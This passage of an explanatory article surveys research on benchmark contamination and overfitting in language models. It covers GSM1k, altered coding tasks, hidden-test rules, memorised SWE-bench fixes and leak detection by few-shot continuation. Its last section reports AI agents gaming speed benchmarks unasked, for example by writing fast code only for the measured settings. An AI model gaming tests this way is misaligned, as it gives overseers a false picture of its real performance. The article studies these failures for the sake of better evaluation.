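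Chen and colleagues also leave out noise in the scores and uncertainty about rivals, and name both as next steps. On Chatbot Arena, noise is what makes it worthwhile to test many variants, so their remedy doesn't address that problem. The organisers would also need to be able to fine-tune every model on the leaderboard, including those whose owners don't allow it.

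## Altered tasks and leaked test questions

Fine-tuning every model equally evens out differences in how much they have trained on a task, but it can't erase test questions a model has already memorized. Most developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders can't check it directly for leaked test questions. Instead, they can rewrite the test and see whether the score holds, or look for test questions in the text a model produces.

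### A fresh copy of a school maths test

GSM8K's test questions and answers have been public since OpenAI released the benchmark in 2021, so anyone who crawls the web for training text may pick them up. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues at the data company Scale AI therefore had people write GSM1k, a new test of 1,205 problems in the same style, without help from language models. This group is not the one behind train-before-test.

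Each writer saw three GSM8K problems of a given length and wrote a new one that needed the same number of steps. A second person then solved it without seeing the answer. The group discarded every problem on which the two answers differed, which cut the set from 2,108 problems to 1,419. A final audit removed 44 more. The new problems tended to have slightly larger numbers as answers, which are harder for language models, so the group dropped problems until the answers were similar in size to those in GSM8K.

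As a check that GSM1k was no harder than GSM8K, the test it copies, 14 people had 15 minutes on each. They solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k. Another 19 people tried to spot the one GSM1k problem in sets of five and succeeded 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, two language models trained only on text from before 2021, also did about equally well on both tests, but they solve so few of these problems that their scores could hardly have revealed a difference.

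Accuracy dropped by up to 8% on the new problems in GSM1k. Nearly every version of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on them, as did several lesser-known models near the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard. The Gemini, GPT and Claude models showed little or no drop, and some Claude models did slightly better on the new problems.

This differs from the SQuAD replication, where the scores of a hundred models fell along one line. If the new problems were only harder, models of similar strength should lose about the same amount. Here the loss depended on who had built the model, so part of some models' lead on GSM8K did not reflect greater skill. The evidence is stronger for model families than for single models, because with tests of this size, a model that solves 80% of the problems can easily score three points higher on one test than on the other by chance.

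A model's score could drop on fresh problems because it was trained on the old ones or on very similar ones. Zhang and colleagues looked for more direct evidence that models had been trained on GSM8K's test set by calculating the probability each model assigned to its text. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to drop further, with a rank correlation of 0.6. They concluded that some models had partly memorised the test, but that memorisation didn't fully explain the drops.

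Even the models with the largest drops could solve new maths problems. Phi-2's score fell by 6%, but it still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which has over 25 times as many parameters.

The reason the leading models were unaffected is less clear. Their developers may have filtered the test out of the training data more carefully, or the models may be good enough at arithmetic that having seen the answers makes no difference. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it would be odd for a company to clean the data for its largest model alone. This inference is reasonable, but it rests on one company. If it is right, a model may show no drop on a new test even though its training data contained the old one.

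### Small changes to familiar coding tasks

Altering an existing benchmark takes less work than writing a new one. In October 2026, Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published MaxxBench, a set of 89 altered tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark for coding agents. They slightly changed each task's requirements or starting code, for example by asking for lowercase filenames, and updated the tests to match.

The company Datacurve tried to prevent contamination when it made DeepSWE. According to Epoch AI, it wrote the 113 tasks from scratch for 91 open-source projects and never submitted the solutions to those projects, which would have made them public. At the launch in May 2026, GPT-5.5 led with 70% and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 24%, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. Scores rose quickly after that.

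*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer models on the original and altered versions of the 89 tasks. The table gives the percentage of attempts that passed.

| Version of the tasks | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.8 | 83.8 | 8.0 |
| Altered | 62.5 | 68.0 | 5.5 |
| Drop, points | 13.3 | 15.8 | |

Both drops are too large to be due to chance. Kimi K3.1 Pro is also unlikely to have been trained on the altered tasks, because it came out on 23 October, only three days after MaxxBench (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

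Qin and colleagues suggest that leading models may be overfitting to specific benchmarks. The altered tasks could also just be harder, since an added requirement is one more thing to get wrong. An agent that meets the original requirements 80% of the time, and an extra one 85% of the time, would score 68% without having memorised anything. Zhang and colleagues could rule out a difference in difficulty for GSM1k because they had people try both versions, but Qin and colleagues report no such check.

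Two other checks would help. One is to run models released before DeepSWE, which can't have trained on it. If they also lose about 14 points, the altered tasks are harder. The other is to run the failed answers against the original tests. An agent that overlooked the change and wrote the original solution would pass those tests, while an agent that lacked the skill to solve the task would often fail them too.

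Kimi K3.1 Pro kept about two-thirds of its lead over DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on the altered tasks. This evidence is weak because each model attempted each altered task only twice, which leaves a margin of error of roughly ten points on the lead. The results suggest that 83.8% overstates how often Kimi would succeed on slightly different work, but they don't show that its advantage over DeepSeek was false.

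### Hidden rules that a model should not know

More specific evidence of contamination comes from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for AI agents, graded with tests that the agent never sees. Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker reported in November 2026 that Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules found only in those tests, as if they were part of its instructions, in 23.3% of its attempts. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When the researchers edited a task to contradict one of the rules, Kimi K3.1 Pro still followed the old rule.

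Qin and colleagues repeated part of this work. They had another language model check what each agent wrote for hidden rules that the agent could not have found in the task or in its files. They found apparent cases on 9 of 63 tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro and on 1 of 63 for Kimi K3. When they prompted the models to list their instructions, the counts rose to 34 of 66 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 6 of 66 for Kimi K3.

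One task is to harmonise a melody in the style of a Bach chorale. The instructions don't mention vocal ranges, but Kimi K3.1 Pro listed the same ranges for all four voices as the hidden test uses. Any choir textbook gives similar ranges, so a model might produce them without having seen the test. Some of the 34 cases are probably educated guesses like this, and the 6 cases for Kimi K3 give a rough idea of how many. The conflict with edited instructions is better evidence that a model has seen the test, because a model that was only guessing sensible rules should follow the instructions when they contradict its guess.

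### Getting a model to recite the test

OpenAI checked whether models had memorized answers to SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark on which nearly every leading developer had reported scores. It contains 500 tasks based on real bugs in public Python projects. The model gets a bug report and the unfixed code, and its fix must pass hidden tests.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task over 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. All three models reproduced the original programmers' fix, or exact wording from the task, for some of the bugs. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's identification number. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them, so OpenAI had another model check the conversations for this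 and reviewed the published examples by hand.

Remembering a fix is especially useful on this benchmark because many of its tests are faulty. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve reliably, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%. Some tests require a detail that the task never mentions, such as a particular function name, so they reject correct solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, it recalled that a later version of the software had added an "edit_only" parameter, which the hidden tests required but the task did not mention.

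OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and argues that gains on it "increasingly reflect how much the model was exposed to the benchmark". Its examples show that models were exposed, but OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points that exposure added. The models may also have learned the fixes from the projects' own code and release notes rather than from a copy of the benchmark. The effect on the score is the same, but a developer who deleted every copy of SWE-bench Verified from the training data could still have trained on its answers.

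### Twenty benchmarks and four base models

Qin and colleagues found a way to detect leaks in base models that doesn't involve asking about any particular question. It relies on the fact that a base model simply continues the text it receives. Their procedure, few-shot continuation, works like this:

1. Give the model a few solved examples and one question from a benchmark's test set.
2. Switch off the rules that normally end its output, so that it keeps writing after it has answered.
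3. Compare any further questions it writes with the rest of the test set, leaving out everything that was in the prompt.
4. Count a test question as leaked only if the model has reproduced the whole question, all its answer options or its passage, and the reference answer.

The match must be word for word, apart from capital letters and spacing. For a programming problem, the model must reproduce the benchmark's own solution, and a different program that works doesn't count.

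Earlier researchers had tested whether models could finish a test question from its first half, but a model can sometimes guess the second half from the first. In this procedure, the prompt contains no part of the question that the model reproduces. In one case, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered a question from OpenBookQA, a science benchmark, and then wrote 15 more questions in the order of the test set, 14 of them perfectly. After a problem from HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, it wrote out the next four, including a typing error, "examble", from the original.

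The table gives the share of each test set that Qin and colleagues counted as leaked, for 7 of the 20 benchmarks. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview (Tencent) | MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
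| GPQA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MMLU | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| WinoGrande | 12.7% | 12.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |
| HellaSwag | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The WinoGrande figures are not evidence of leaked test questions. The dataset's sentences come in pairs that differ by one word. For example, one sentence says that Sarah was a much better surgeon than Maria, so someone "always got the easier cases", and the other replaces "easier" with "harder". A model that has just seen one sentence can write the other even if that sentence is new to it, which is why all four models have similar figures.

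A zero is also not proof that the training data were clean. A model may have learned from a question without being able to recite it word for word. The procedure can also miss questions that a model could recite, because Qin and colleagues had to limit the length of the output. On MMLU they allowed 256 tokens, enough for only a few questions.

The title goes further than the evidence, because four base models from one period can show that leaks exist and that developers differ enormously, but not that the problem is accelerating. The matches also don't show whether anyone at Baidu deliberately put the test sets into the training data.

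### Scores with the leaked questions marked wrong

To see how much the leaks could affect the results, Qin and colleagues recalculated each model's scores with every leaked question marked wrong, which they call the Anti-Hack score. The table gives averages over the 20 benchmarks. The last column uses a looser rule, which counts a question as leaked even if the model did not reproduce the options or the answer.

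| Base model | Original average | Leaked questions marked wrong | The same, looser rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 | 60.9 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 | 71.1 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 | 76.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 | 74.5 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last. The new score is a lower bound because it counts every leaked question as wrong, even one that the model would have answered correctly without having seen it before, so the fall doesn't show that ERNIE is the weakest of the four. With 96.3% of the HumanEval problems marked wrong, the highest possible score was 3.7%, which ERNIE reached by solving all six remaining problems.

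Dividing the adjusted score by the share of questions that did not leak shows how well ERNIE did on those questions alone.

| Benchmark | ERNIE, all questions | Leaked questions marked wrong | ERNIE, other questions only | Best of the other three models, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 91.2 | 17.2 | 86 | 85.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 98.6 | 14.2 | 97 | 95.8 |
| MMLU | 86.9 | 80.6 | 87 | 84.7 |
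| GPQA | 59.2 | 32.8 | 50 | 50.9 |

On GPQA, ERNIE's eight-point lead disappears. It answered about 76% of the leaked questions correctly and 50% of the others, so the lead may well have come from the leak. On GSM8K, most of its lead disappears, leaving it slightly ahead of the other models. On MMLU, its lead hardly changes.

Averaged over all 20 benchmarks, ERNIE scores about 84 on the questions not counted as leaked, and the other models score between 78 and 80. This overstates ERNIE's ability, because a model that can recite 80% of a test set has probably seen the other 20% as well. Still, it shows that ERNIE's fall from first to last depends on giving no credit for leaked questions. Without the leaks, ERNIE's average would lie between 68.6 and 85.2, a range that includes the averages of all three other models.

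Even the lower bound holds only for leaks that the procedure detected. HumanEval+ uses the same 164 problems as HumanEval, with more thorough tests and, in many cases, different reference solutions. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the HumanEval+ problem descriptions, but only 6.1% together with the HumanEval+ solution. Under the strict rule, it therefore keeps a score of 78.7 on HumanEval+ but falls to 3.7 on HumanEval.

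The adjustment can also lower a model's score for matches that are not real leaks. These averages count the WinoGrande matches as leaks, and those matches account for more than a third of the small losses of DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Hy3-preview. The two models lost almost nothing to real leaks that the procedure could find.

### When an AI system does the optimising

In these cases, people built the models and chose how to train them. AI systems can now also search for improvements themselves, using a benchmark score to judge what works. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) measured how many of the resulting gains hold elsewhere. The task was to speed up programs for graphics chips rather than to process language. An advantage of this task is that anyone can read the winning program and see why it failed.

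The 22 programming tasks included 10 from scientific computing and 12 from cryptography. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each started from a working program and proposed a new version. Gallego's software tested each new version for correctness and speed in a few settings, such as particular grid sizes, and kept it if it beat the previous best. The model then received the results and proposed another version. The final program ran once in a setting that the search had not used.

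In 53 of the 65 searches, the final program was at least 5% faster than the original in the measured settings. Of these gains, 37 held in the new setting, and Gallego went through the 16 that did not one by one. In the table, 2× means twice as fast as the original program, and anything below 1× is slower.

| Why the gain failed | Number | Example | Measured settings | New setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
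| Only the measured settings were properly optimised | 9 | GPT-5.5, Fourier transform | 2.95× | 0.23× |
| The program gave wrong results elsewhere | 2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, cryptographic proof | 36.5× | Wrong |
| The strategy suited only the measured data | 3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, sorting numbers into groups | 6.87× | 1.02× |
| The hardware left no room for a gain | 2 | Opus 4.7, wave simulation | 1.26× | 1.00× |

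The instructions asked for programs that would work in any setting, and nobody had told the models to game the test. In one cryptography task, every measured setting used polynomials of degree 2. Opus 4.7 wrote a fast method for degree 2, which it described as "the benchmark case", and left a slow one for everything else. The program became eight times faster in the measured settings and 10% slower at degree 3.

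The 30% failure rate includes two cases caused by hardware limits rather than by the models, and it leaves out four other suspicious programs. The instructions for three of the tasks had mistakenly revealed the setting reserved for the final check, and in four searches the model wrote a special route for that setting too, and passed. When Gallego reran those tasks without the information, none of the special routes reappeared. Without its special route, one GPT-5.5 program ran at 0.68 times the original speed in the final check, compared with 2.31 times when the model had been shown the setting. Adding these four programs and leaving out the two hardware cases gives 18 of 53, or about a third.

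Luu's *The benchmarkpocalypse* describes a similar result with a tool for searching text by patterns. Coding agents working on the tool scored well on a fairly comprehensive public set of speed tests, but they overfitted to it. Telling them that a hidden set of tests would decide the result helped, but on that set the tool was still about 2.4 times slower than the fastest general-purpose one. A coding agent also wrote the hidden tests, so this figure is a little uncertain.

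The research agents that Bertran and colleagues studied also chose each step based on earlier scores, but they overfitted much less, probably because the tests were different. Gallego's programs ran in only a few settings and could check which one they were in, so a separate route for each was an easy way to gain speed. That is much harder when a model faces thousands of different sentences. Gallego recommends reserving final checks that a program can't list in advance. In one task, the final check changed the distribution of the input numbers rather than a setting the program could read. No model wrote a special route for it, and the gains that failed there failed because the strategy itself was too narrow.
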